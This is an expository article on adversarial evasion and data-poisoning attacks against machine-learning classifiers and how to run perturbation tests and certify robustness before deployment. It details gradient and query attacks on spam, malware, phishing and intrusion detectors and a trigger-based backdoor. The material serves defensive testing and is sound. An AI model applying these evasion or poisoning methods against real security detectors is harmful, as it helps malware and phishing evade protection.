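# Evasion and data-poisoning attacks on machine-learning classifiers: perturbation testing before deployment

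## Classifiers, evasion and poisoning: the terms and the threat models

A machine-learning classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, program files into malicious and harmless ones, or photographs into kinds of animal. Its developers fit the sorting rules to labelled examples instead of writing them by hand. An attacker can therefore target it in two ways. In an *evasion attack*, the attacker leaves the trained classifier unchanged and alters an input so that the classifier mislabels it, as a spammer does by misspelling a telltale word. In *data poisoning*, the attacker changes or adds training examples so that the trained classifier misbehaves.

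Developers can use perturbation testing to check how well a classifier resists evasion before they deploy it. A tester takes inputs that the classifier labels correctly, searches for small changes that make it mislabel them, and reports the percentage of inputs for which the search finds no such change. That percentage means little unless the tester also states what the attacker knows and may change.

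### How a classifier learns, and where an attacker gets in

A classifier receives an input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image or the number of times each keyword occurs in a file. It combines these with its internal numbers, the *weights*, to produce a score for each category, and the category with the highest score becomes the label. With two categories, a single score is enough. For example, a spam filter can label an input as spam if its score is above zero and legitimate if it is below.

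Training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce the *loss*, a measure of error that is close to zero when the classifier confidently gives the right label and grows as it puts more confidence in a wrong one. The training program computes a *gradient*, a list of slopes that gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. It then nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps many times. An evasion attacker can use the same calculus to change the input instead. The attacker holds the weights fixed, computes the slope of the loss with respect to each number in the input, and nudges the input in the direction that raises the loss.

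*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a standard vocabulary published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It divides a model's life into a training stage, where poisoning happens, and a deployment stage, where evasion happens. It also distinguishes data poisoning from *model poisoning*, in which the attacker tampers with the weights directly.

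An attacker can often poison a classifier without access to its owner's training database. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov point out that security firms gather malware for training from web repositories and from honeypots (decoy machines set up to attract attacks), so an attacker can supply the data. If the owner retrains the classifier on incoming data, each retraining gives the attacker another chance.

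### From spam filters to deep networks

Evasion attacks were first studied on spam filters. In 2004 John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the POPFile spam filter, described mailing himself one message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words to each copy. He used the copies that got through to train a second, "evil" filter, which gradually learned which words worked, according to a BBC article quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004). Dalvi and colleagues that same year, and Lowd and Meek shortly afterwards, studied the problem formally and showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could fool a linear spam filter while leaving the message readable. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) count these as the first adversarial examples and complain, with some justice, that later researchers kept dating the subject to 2014 and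 rediscovering what was already known.

Poisoning followed in 2006, with an attack on a system that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues poisoned a spam filter with junk mail full of words from ordinary correspondence, so that the filter began to block legitimate messages. In 2012 Biggio and colleagues treated poisoning as an optimisation problem. They attacked support vector machines, which separate two classes by the boundary with the widest margin. The classifiers were trained on 100 images to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. In the runs they show, adding one crafted training image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. This is a worst case, because the attacker knew the training data and a single image made up a larger share of it than it would in a commercial system. Still, the crafted image did much more harm than an ordinary image with the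 wrong label.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues did the same for evasion. They attacked detectors that identified malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. Removing content tends to break a PDF, but adding to it is easy, so they allowed only additions. Adding five to ten keywords got a malicious file past a linear detector almost every time.

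In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep neural networks, which had recently become the best image classifiers available. They coined the term "adversarial examples" and made the subject famous by showing that, for every network they studied and every image they tried, they could find a barely visible change that led to a wrong label.

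### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An *adversarial example* is an input altered on purpose, within stated limits, that the classifier gets wrong. The usual way to write down the search for one is as a maximisation:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, y its true label, f the classifier and L the loss. The attacker looks for the change to the input, δ (the *perturbation*), that makes the loss as large as possible. The *perturbation budget* ε is the largest change that the test allows. If the classifier mislabels x + δ, then x + δ is an adversarial example. Solving this problem exactly is computationally impractical for most deep networks, so attack algorithms approximate the solution, and a failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget.

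Szegedy and colleagues looked instead for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. The fixed budget suits testing better because every classifier faces the same limit. It also fits a determined attacker. Biggio and colleagues observe that a slight shift of the threshold easily stops a file that barely evades a detector, so a sensible attacker uses the whole budget to try to make the detector confidently wrong.

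The bars in ‖δ‖ stand for a *norm*, a rule for measuring the size of a change. Three are common:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input. A budget of 0.02 lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than 0.02.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square each change, add up the squares, take the square root.
- The ℓ0 norm counts how many inputs changed, however much each of them did.

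The PDF attack used a fourth norm, ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Here, that sum equaled the number of keywords added.

For images, these norms approximate what a person would notice. *Winning the Battle for Secure ML*, an open textbook (Maaroof, 2025), includes in the definition that a human viewer can't see the change, as when a picture of a kitten still looks like a kitten but the classifier labels it a dog. This doesn't carry over well to malware, where the altered file has to run and still do its damage. A change with a small norm can break the file or make it harmless, while a file altered by a large norm may still run and do damage.

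### A worked example

A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one has 1,000 inputs, each weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and the attacker may change each input by at most ε = 0.02. An email scores +0.6, which means spam.

The attacker lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.02 and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.02. Each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. A thousand changes lower it by 1.0, to −0.4, and the email passes as legitimate.

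If a coin toss instead decides the direction of each change, the changes are the same size as before, but most of them cancel out. The typical shift is √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03, so the email's score stays at roughly 0.6. The score would cross zero only if the tosses landed about 19 standard deviations from their average, which for practical purposes never happens. A tester who tried only random noise would therefore pass this classifier.

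Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give the general form of the argument. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the chosen changes shift the score by ε × m × n, which grows in proportion to n, while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. Random changes average to zero, and their typical effect grows only with the square root of n. The chosen changes therefore have about 32 times the typical effect of random ones at 1,000 inputs, and close to 390 times for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has about 150,000 inputs.

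The choice of norm matters just as much. The attacker's perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.02 and an ℓ2 norm of about 0.63. A perturbation with the same ℓ2 norm, applied to a single input, moves the score by only 0.03. An attacker with an ℓ0 budget of 20 inputs, each of which may change by up to 1.0, can again move the score by 1.0. A claim that a classifier is "robust to small changes" is therefore incomplete without the norm and the budget.

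Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered images and 99% of those altered with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. People can still read the altered images.

They also argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they behave too much like linear classifiers, but the evidence for this is weaker. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this linearity assumption directly and found that an image and its adversarial counterpart do not lie on the same linear piece of the network's function. The function bends more along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic above is therefore exact for linear classifiers but at best approximate for deep ones.

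Deep networks are also more vulnerable to crafted changes than to random ones, whatever the cause. Szegedy and colleagues reduced one small network's accuracy on its training images to zero with crafted changes that averaged 0.058 per pixel. The network had two hidden layers. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors.

### Threat models

A *threat model* is the set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The budget and rules like "add keywords, never remove them" define part of what the attacker can change. Biggio and Roli divide the attacker's knowledge into four components: the training data, the features the classifier uses, the learning algorithm, and the trained weights.

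An attacker with *white-box* access knows all of them and can compute the gradient directly. Few real attackers have this much access, but testers assume it because it shows the worst case. An attacker with *black-box* access can only submit inputs and see the output, which is sometimes a confidence score for each category and sometimes just the label. Even so, Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Anything between these two levels of access is called *gray-box*. Biggio and Roli add that every attacker knows something about the target. Anyone who attacks an image classifier, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and can guess fairly well what sort of pictures its developers trained it on.

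An attacker without the weights can also train a substitute model. In the PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues simulated an attacker who trained a copy on 100 files labelled by the target detector, then crafted evasions against the copy. These got past the real detector only slightly less often than white-box attacks did. The method relies on *transfer*, the tendency of one model's adversarial examples to fool another. Transfer does occur, but not reliably. Szegedy and colleagues measured it between two small digit networks of slightly different size at 20% in one direction and 7% in the other.

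### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it still labels correctly after a given attack has altered them within the budget. If a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 test images right, its clean accuracy is 95%. If an attack then finds adversarial examples for 400 of those 950, its robust accuracy is 55%.

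Accuracy on clean data and accuracy under attack can rank classifiers differently. Biggio and Roli describe two hypothetical classifiers, where the one that is more accurate on clean data loses accuracy faster as the attack gets stronger. A buyer who expects attacks should therefore prefer the other. *Adversarial training*, a leading defence against evasion, trains a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns.

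Robust accuracy is defined against a given attack. A stronger attack may find adversarial examples that this one missed, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one. The figure is exact for the linear classifier of 3s and 7s, because simple arithmetic gives the worst possible perturbation. For other models it can be far too high. The neural networks in the PDF study at first seemed much more robust than the support vector machines, but the attack had stalled because the networks' gradients were almost zero for most malicious files. When Biggio and colleagues added a term to the attack that made each file more like legitimate ones, many more evasions succeeded against the same networks.

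### Poisoning, sorted by goal

NIST classifies poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. *Availability poisoning* lowers overall accuracy until the classifier is useless, as in the 2008 attack on the spam filter. *Targeted poisoning* makes the classifier mislabel a few particular inputs, such as a piece of malware the attacker plans to release later. This is easy for an attacker who controls the training labels, so researchers mostly study the *clean-label* version, in which someone else assigns them. Malware classifiers are often trained this way, since anyone can submit a file but antivirus engines label it.

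*Backdoor poisoning* plants a behaviour that appears only when an input carries a chosen pattern, the *trigger*. The attacker must put the trigger into the training data and later into the inputs they want the classifier to get wrong.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared an availability attack with a backdoor on small sets of handwritten digits. When they gave 20% of the training images random wrong labels, the clean accuracy of a linear model fell from 90% to 83%, a drop that any routine test would show. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point. For the backdoor, they stamped a small white square in the corner of 5% of the training images and relabelled those images as zeros. The random forest classified every stamped test image as a zero, while its clean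 accuracy was 94.80%, compared with 94.75% without the poison.

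## How a perturbation test is run before deployment

In a perturbation test, the tester writes down a threat model and a pass mark, picks test inputs and attacks, runs the attacks, checks that they worked, and compares the result with the pass mark. Most of the difficulty is in choosing and running the attacks.

### Threat model, pass mark and inputs

A threat model for a malware detector might describe an attacker who knows the weights, wants malicious files to pass as harmless, and can add content to a file but not remove any. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to perturbation tests, tells testers to assume that the attacker knows how the classifier and its defences work. Testers may treat a value as secret only if the owner can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system.

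The pass mark specifies the norm, the budget, the attacks and the lowest acceptable robust accuracy. It usually also sets a minimum clean accuracy, since a defence that ruins performance on ordinary inputs may be useless. An image classifier might need 60% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The tester should set the mark before seeing any results, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose a budget at which the classifier passes.

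The pass rate a classifier needs depends on its use, and largely on how many tries the attacker gets. If a detector still catches 60% of malicious files after they are altered to evade it, an attacker with five unrelated files will get at least one through about 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵).

The tester draws inputs at random from labelled data that the classifier did not train on and that resembles the data it will process in use. An attacker trying to evade a malware detector benefits only when it classifies a malicious file as harmless, so the tester can perturb only malicious files and report the detection rate under attack. The tester still needs harmless files to measure false alarms on clean data.

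### Attacks that follow the gradient

The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of the largest allowed size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. The same step evaded the linear spam filter with 1,000 inputs. On a deep network it is only a guess, because the slopes can change along the way, but it is often good enough. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, a small network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the images altered with a budget of 0.25. FGSM needs only one gradient per input, so it is useful for quick checks. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on it alone, since some models withstand this single step but fail against slightly more careful attacks.

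*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)))

The step size is α, and Π is the *projection*, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For the ℓ∞ norm, the projection clips each number to within ε of its original value. For the ℓ2 norm, it shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε.

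A small example shows both the steps and the projection. Take a spam filter with two inputs, each equal to 0.50 for a certain spam message. Write d₁ and d₂ for the attacker's changes to them, and suppose that near this message

score = 0.08 − d₁ − 0.4d₂ + 10d₁d₂

A score above zero means spam. The budget is ε = 0.10 and the step size is α = 0.06. The true label is spam, so lowering the score raises the loss, and the attacker moves each input in the direction that lowers the score.

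1. At the start, the score's slope is −1 for the first input and −0.4 for the second. The attacker raises both by 0.06, to 0.56, and the score falls from 0.08 to 0.032.
2. At the new point, the slopes are −1 + 10 × 0.06 = −0.4 and −0.4 + 10 × 0.06 = +0.2. Raising the second input would now raise the score. The attacker therefore raises the first by another 0.06, to 0.62, and lowers the second by 0.06, to 0.50. The first input is now 0.12 from its original value, which is over budget, so the projection moves it back to 0.60. The score is 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.02, and the message passes as legitimate.

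FGSM fails on the same message. It raises both inputs by the full 0.10, and the score becomes 0.08 − 0.10 − 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.04, so the classifier still labels the message spam.

PGD can also get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though the loss is higher somewhere else. Testers therefore usually run it from several random points inside the budget and count the input as broken if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they allowed that there might be isolated points with higher loss that gradients rarely lead to.

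### Attacks that look for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD take a budget and try to cause an error within it. *Minimum-norm* attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013. The best-known version comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It picks a wrong label t and minimises

‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max(highest other score − score of t, 0)

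The first term, the squared ℓ2 norm, keeps the change small. The second is positive until t has the highest score, then zero. The constant c sets the balance between them. The attack tends to leave the input unchanged if c is too small, and makes a bigger change than it needs to if c is too large. Carlini and Wagner therefore run the minimisation repeatedly, using a binary search to find the smallest c that still produces the wrong label.

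Their perturbations were so small that rounding could undo them. The attack treats a pixel as any number from 0 to 1, while an image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. They therefore round every adversarial image and, if rounding makes the attack fail, repair the image by changing one pixel at a time. They count only valid images as successes.

### Attacks that only send queries

Some attackers can't compute gradients, and some classifiers have misleading ones. Testers cover both cases with attacks that use only the classifier's outputs. *Square Attack*, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, is a random search that needs the scores for each category. It tries to lower the *margin*, which *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) gives as

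f_y(x′) − max f_k(x′) over all k ≠ y

The margin is the score of the true label y minus the highest score of any other label, and the classifier makes an error once the margin drops below zero. In each round, the attack picks a random square patch of the image, changes its pixels by as much as the budget allows, and keeps the change if the margin falls. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule, as *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) describes. On photographs, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier attack of this kind.

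If the classifier returns only a label, a tester can use the Boundary Attack, which moves along the border between two labels to find a point closer to the original input. Carlini and colleagues note that the attack often finds changes about as small as the best white-box attacks do, but needs many more queries.

### AutoAttack

PGD leaves the tester to choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and a poor choice inflates the score. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

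- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It takes 100 steps and uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right label.
- **APGD-DLR** is the same search with a different loss. It runs once for each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores, with 100 steps each time.
- **FAB** is a minimum-norm attack. It also aims at nine wrong labels in turn, with 100 steps for each.
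- **Square Attack** gets 5,000 queries.

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the whole budget. After 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 of its 100 steps, it checks whether to halve the step size. It does so if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best result has not improved since then and the step size did not change last time. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far. The search therefore starts broad and narrows as the steps run out. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six hand-set versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models.

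The second loss deals with very confident classifiers. Suppose the scores for three categories are 10, 4 and 2, and the first is correct. The cross-entropy loss is about 0.003. If the developer multiplies all the scores by 100, every label stays the same, but the loss drops to about 10⁻²⁶¹. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, and the gradient disappears with it. The *difference of logits ratio* (DLR), named after the raw scores or "logits", avoids this by dividing one gap between scores by another:

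DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

In the example, it is −(10 − 4)/(10 − 2) = −0.75 both before and after the multiplication. The version AutoAttack uses to target a chosen label also includes the fourth-highest score.

AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if it withstands all four attacks, because different attacks succeed on different inputs. On one model that Croce and Hein tested, robust accuracy was 40.0% under APGD-CE, 32.3% under APGD-DLR, 79.3% under FAB and 20.4% under Square Attack, but 18.5% under all four together.

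AutoAttack uses the same settings across datasets, models and norms, so the tester supplies only the model, the inputs, the norm and the perturbation budget. For classifiers that use random numbers when they label an input, it averages 20 gradients at each step of APGD and leaves out FAB. AutoAttack is intended as a minimum test for new defences. It can't replace an *adaptive attack*, which is designed for the specific defence being tested, and Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without adaptive attacks to be of very little use.

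### Cost and tools

According to the Alan Turing Institute's guide *Adversarial Robustness Testing*, generating strong adversarial examples often takes 10 to 100 times as much computation as ordinary classification. This range fits short runs of PGD, where each step needs one forward pass to compute the scores and one backward pass to compute the gradient. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) used 20 steps from each of three random starts, for a total of 120 passes per image.

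AutoAttack needs far more passes through the model. APGD-CE takes 200 and APGD-DLR takes 1,800. FAB needs two forward passes and one backward pass per step, according to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), or about 2,700 in all. Square Attack adds 5,000. An input that withstands every attack therefore takes about 9,700 passes, compared with one for ordinary classification. A tester can save time by dropping inputs that an earlier attack has broken. Even without this saving, 10,000 images would take under three hours on hardware that handles 10,000 passes a second. Carlini and Wagner's attack needs even more passes at the settings they used to compare loss functions. It tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 400,000 passes per input, although 1,000 steps usually gave nearly the same result.

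Open-source toolkits supply ready-made attacks. The Alan Turing Institute lists the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, SecML-Torch and, for text, TextAttack, and Talluri (2026) adds Microsoft's Counterfit in *AUTO-ART*. But Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that the same attack can be close to the best available in one library and far from it in another.

### Checking that the attacks worked

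When an attack fails, the classifier may be robust or the attack may be faulty. Carlini and colleagues suggest several checks that can tell these apart:

- An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step.
- A larger budget should never lower the attack's success rate. With no limit at all, the attack should succeed on every input, if only by turning it into a real example of another category.
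- With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy should be no better than guessing, because the attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference. If it helps, the attack had not finished.
- White-box attacks should beat query-only attacks and random noise. The tester should check this input by input, because an average can hide inputs that only the weaker attack breaks.

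A failure on the last check often points to *gradient masking*, where gradient-based attacks fail on a model even though adversarial examples exist. These checks catch common mistakes, but they cannot prove that an attack is strong enough. Carlini and colleagues say that a useless defence could pass their whole checklist.

### Reading the result

The headline figure is robust accuracy at the budget in the pass mark. It comes from a sample, so it has a margin of error. For a share p measured on n inputs, the 95% interval is roughly

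p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 60% robust accuracy on 1,000 inputs, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000) ≈ 0.03, so the interval runs from about 57% to 63%. With 100 inputs the margin is almost 10 points, and with 10,000 it is about 1 point. A score of 61% on 1,000 inputs is therefore not enough to show that a classifier meets a 60% pass mark; it would need about 63%. The interval accounts only for random variation in which inputs were sampled. If the attack was weak, the true robust accuracy may be far below the interval.

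One budget can also mislead. Durgule trained two small networks on pictures of clothing, each on adversarial examples of a different size, and tested both with PGD on 10,000 images:

| Budget used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The two classifiers have nearly the same robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1, but at 0.2 the accuracy of one has almost collapsed. A *robustness curve*, which plots robust accuracy against the budget, would show this difference. With a fixed-budget attack such as PGD, the tester has to run the attack again for each budget. A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve in one run, because the tester can sort the inputs by the size of the change that caused each to be misclassified and count how many are still classified correctly at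 each budget.

The *median smallest perturbation* reduces the curve to one number, the budget at which half the inputs have failed. If inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation count as zero, this is where the curve crosses 50%. The crossing is between 0.1 and 0.2 for Durgule's first network and above 0.2 for the second. The median is useful when nobody can justify a particular budget, but it doesn't show how easily the weakest inputs fail, and an attacker would look for those first.

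The report should name the attacks and their settings. *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (2020) contains a good early example, which plots a model's stability against ε under a single-step attack without access to the model's exact gradients. It warns that more steps or exact gradients would probably lower the curve.

### Tables, network traffic and program files

The attacks above treat an input as a list of numbers that can each change independently. This is nearly true for images, apart from rounding, but often false for tables of features. A yes-or-no feature can't be 0.3, and a count of packets must be a whole number. Average packet size depends on the number of packets and the total bytes, so the three have to change together. The attacker also can't control some features, such as the replies that the victim's machine sends.

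Altered malware must still run and do its damage. Carlini and colleagues add that the attacker may not know how the detector turns a file into features.

A tester can deal with this in two ways. The easier way is to keep the gradient attack and extend the projection, so that after each step the attack rounds the counts, resets the features that the attacker can't change, and recalculates those that depend on others. The result may still be a set of feature values that no real file or connection has. The other way is to change the file or traffic itself. The tester lists edits that should preserve function, such as appending unused data to a program or padding packets, and searches for a combination that evades the classifier, usually by querying it. The tester then runs the altered program in an isolated machine, or replays the traffic, and counts an evasion only if the attack still works.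 Every evasion counted this way is real, but a failed search is weaker evidence of robustness, because an attacker may know edits that aren't on the list.

The standard attacks may also need changes. Decision trees, which are common in security products, have no useful gradients, so testers have to build attacks by querying the model or transfer them from another model. AutoAttack as published doesn't work for a detector with only two labels, because its second loss uses the third- and fourth-highest scores.

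### A test of phishing and intrusion detectors

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, ran such a test on two detectors. One classified 11,000 web addresses as phishing or legitimate using 30 features, and the other classified 175,000 network traffic records as normal or malicious using 42. Both were small neural networks with two hidden layers. Rajhans and Khawarey held out a fifth of each dataset for testing and gave the attacker white-box access. They rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and attacked with FGSM and PGD at ten ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.3, so the largest budget let each feature move by up to 0.3 standard deviations. They repeated everything with three random seeds. They summarized each curve of accuracy against budget with a Robustness Index, which is the average accuracy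 over all budgets from zero to the largest.

The phishing detector's clean accuracy was about 91%. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, its accuracy fell to 30% under FGSM but only to 72% under PGD. Its index was 0.62 for FGSM and 0.76 for PGD. The intrusion detector's clean accuracy was 74%, and its index was 0.69 for FGSM and 0.73 for PGD.

These results fail the first of Carlini and colleagues' checks, since the attack with many steps did worse than the attack with one. Rajhans and Khawarey think the projection limits PGD on rescaled features. A simpler explanation is that the steps were too small. Their PGD took 10 steps of 0.01 from the original input, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1. At larger budgets it could not reach the limit, so the projection had no effect. The published index supports this explanation. If accuracy fell linearly from 91% to 72% by a budget of 0.1 and then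 stayed flat, the average would be 0.75, almost exactly the figure they report. Durgule avoided the problem by setting each step to a quarter of the budget, so that 20 steps could cover five times the distance allowed.

The mistake could change whether the phishing detector passes. With a pass mark of 60% accuracy at a budget of 0.3, the detector passes on the PGD figure but fails badly on the FGSM figure. The lower figure is the right one to use, because an adversarial example within the budget counts no matter which attack finds it. A better PGD attack might reduce accuracy to below 30%.

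Rajhans and Khawarey also retrained both detectors with some FGSM examples mixed in. The intrusion detector's clean accuracy was then 73%, but its index rose to 0.78 under FGSM and 0.92 under PGD. The index is an average of robust accuracies, which can't exceed clean accuracy because an input the classifier already gets wrong can't count as robust. There must be an error in the attack, the counting or the table, so these two figures are not evidence that the detector improved.

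The test also put no validity limits on the altered features, so it allowed fractional values that no web page can have. Rajhans and Khawarey defend this as a realistic upper bound on what an attacker can do, but that holds only for attackers who stay within the same budget. The largest budget was 0.3 standard deviations, and an attacker can change one of the phishing features, the number of dashes in an address, by far more than that. A yes-or-no feature has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so switching it from no to yes moves it by at least 2 standard deviations, nearly seven times the largest budget. The test therefore excluded simple changes that a phisher could make in a minute.

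## What theory and formal guarantees establish

Testing with attacks gives only an upper bound on a classifier's true robust accuracy, and a lower bound requires a proof, because however many attacks the tester runs, they can miss adversarial examples that exist.

A *certificate* is a proof that no change within the budget alters the label the classifier assigns to a given input. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on accuracy under attacks within that budget, because a proof method can fail on a robust input.

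### How far apart the bounds can be

For a linear classifier, the two bounds are equal. In the first worked example, an attacker with budget ε can lower the email's score of 0.6 by at most 50ε. The email provably stays in the spam folder if ε is below 0.012, and the attack succeeds if ε is just above that.

For deep networks, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can be wide. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, used adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The network had 41.62% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A verification program, given up to 600 seconds per image, could not certify any of the first 500 images, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 42%. A second network, trained to be easy to verify, scored 36.80%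 under AutoAttack and 35.8% certified on the first 500 images, which leaves an uncertainty of about one percentage point. This came with lower clean accuracy, 55% compared with the first network's 78%.

AutoAttack is strong, but it can miss adversarial examples, so the first network's true figure may not be close to 42%. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built networks with errors that it misses. They picked points near the edge of the budget and trained each network to mislabel those points, while correctly labelling the adversarial examples that PGD had found over the last 300 rounds of training. They then ran AutoAttack, and PGD with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps, and kept only the planted errors that both missed, which left 206 across 26 small networks. In the two networks they examined closely, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from an input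 that the network labelled correctly. Mądry and colleagues had acknowledged that isolated points like these might exist, but nobody knows how often ordinary training produces them.

### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives certificates for networks of any size by certifying a different classifier built on top of the network f. This *smoothed classifier* makes many copies of an input, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and returns the label that f gives most often.

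A small change to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. Suppose that f gives the top label with probability at least p_A, and every other label with probability at most p_B. The smoothed classifier's label then stays the same for every change whose ℓ2 norm is below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. A tester who knows only p_A can set p_B to 1 − p_A, which reduces the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

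With σ = 0.5 and a top-label probability of at least 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The proof uses the base classifier that a shift would harm most, among all those that give the top label at least 90% of the time. This classifier is linear, with its boundary at right angles to the shift. A shift of length d cuts its top-label probability to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5), which is 74% at d = 0.32 and 50% at d = 0.64, where the vote can flip. Because such a classifier exists, nobody can prove a larger radius from the 90% figure alone. Knowing also that no other label has a probability above 2% increases the radius to 0.83.

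Nobody can compute p_A, the probability that a neural network gives a noisy copy of an image its most likely label, exactly, so the tester estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and a confidence limit with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. To claim that p_A is at least 0.9, the network has to give about 90,300 of the copies that label. Even if all 100,000 receive it, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, took 110 seconds.

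Predicting a label without certifying it takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can engineer close votes to make the classifier abstain. When a malware detector abstains, someone has to decide what to do with the unlabeled file.

More noise gives a larger radius but lowers accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for an ImageNet classifier that first cleans up each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. With σ = 0.5, the classifier certifies 64.4% of images at radius 0.5, 52.4% at radius 1.0 and none at 2.0. With σ = 1.0, the figures are 47.8%, 37.4% and 24.0%. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. The 2025 paper's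 own method chooses a noise level for each input. It certifies more images than earlier methods of that kind at radii of 0.5 to 1.5, but fewer than the classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 at radii 0.5 and 1.0.

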